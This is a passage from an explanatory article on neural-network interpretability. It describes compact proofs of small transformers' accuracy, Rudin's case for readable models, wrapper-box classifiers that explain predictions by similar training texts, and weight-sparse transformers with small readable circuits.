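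One likely cause is that the directions in which a network's activity varies most may not be the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature stayed at chance level until the researchers kept four. Some of the loss might disappear if researchers chose the directions using more varied data, but they would need to know in advance which unfamiliar inputs to include.

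### Proofs about small transformers

Tests like these cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to measure how good an explanation of a network's internals is.

One study trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, so "it outputs the largest number" is a short, broad and faithful description of a typical network's outputs.

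A proof can use the explanation of the internals to guarantee something about the network's behavior without running it on every input, but how much it can guarantee depends on how complete the explanation is. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst case. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

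| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its three paths | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Splitting the network into its paths made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof another 16 times shorter but weakened the guarantee by 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose internals fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

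The missing 30 points in the last row show how much the explanation leaves unexplained, not mistakes by the network. The network's weights contain many small deviations from the explanation, which look like noise and do little harm in practice. Nobody has a short argument that they don't add up, so a short proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. In some of the shortest proofs, this reduces the guarantee to almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that the same thing will happen across the layers of deeper networks, but the networks they studied had only one layer and no MLP blocks.

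### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of trying to explain models they can't. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace the model, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. A bank that gives each favourable fact one point and approves at two points can publish that rule as its explanation. The explanation is then correct for every applicant, but the bank still has to determine whether the rule makes good enough decisions.

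This argument is strongest for data such as income and debt, where each fact means something on its own. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a readable rule about pixels or words tends to be inaccurate or enormous. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) accept that classic readable models tend to perform worse than modern neural networks, and propose a compromise in which a network turns each text into a list of numbers and a simple model makes the prediction from those numbers.

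One version takes a vote among the training texts whose numbers are closest to the new text's. Another uses a decision tree and takes the vote among the training texts that reached the same leaf as the new text. The explanation of a prediction is the list of training texts that voted.

Suppose a bank decides by a vote among the 100 past applicants most similar to the new one. Su and colleagues describe three options, each of which gives something up:

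- The bank can use all 100 and show all 100. The decision is as accurate as possible and the explanation is complete, but few applicants will read it.
- It can use all 100 and show five. The explanation is short, but it hides 95 of the votes. Su and colleagues would choose the five so that most of them agree with the decision, which can make a 51–49 vote look like a clear one.
- It can use only five and show all five. The explanation is short and complete, but the decision is probably less accurate.

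In their tests, the simple models lost little accuracy. With three language models, their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's on detecting toxic text, and within three points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a simple model can nearly match the network's accuracy and still do worse in other ways. One decision tree was only 0.2 points less accurate than its network at detecting toxic text, but the share of toxic texts it caught fell from 73.9% to 62.1%.

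The most compact version groups the training texts into two or three clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster centre. It performed about as well as the others, but a centre is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so a complete explanation would have to show every text in the cluster. To reverse a typical prediction about toxicity, the researchers had to remove 6,377 training texts, compared with 211 for the version that uses the nearest texts.

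Su and colleagues stress that these explanations describe the simple model, which can disagree with the original network. The explanations are also incomplete, because the network still computes which texts are similar. A user whose post is labelled toxic can see which posts it resembles, but not what they have in common or what would make it resemble other posts. To predict the label of a new post, the user would have to run the network.

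### Sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

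One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. The model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is overwritten, but overwriting the circuit severely impairs its performance.

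Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model fail to detect the nesting. The researchers confirmed this failure in the model and in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The explanation thus predicted a failure that nobody had seen, whereas the simplified bracket models that Friedman and colleagues studied matched their originals on familiar inputs but went wrong on new ones.

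For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger sparse models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

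A readable circuit also doesn't make the whole model readable. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple to study by hand, and each took about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can play different roles in different circuits, and a list explaining each of ten million weights would be too long to read. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

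Researchers have begun to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing transformer, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect in a second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon. A sparse model used in this way is a surrogate, so researchers again have to measure how closely it matches the original, and on which inputs.
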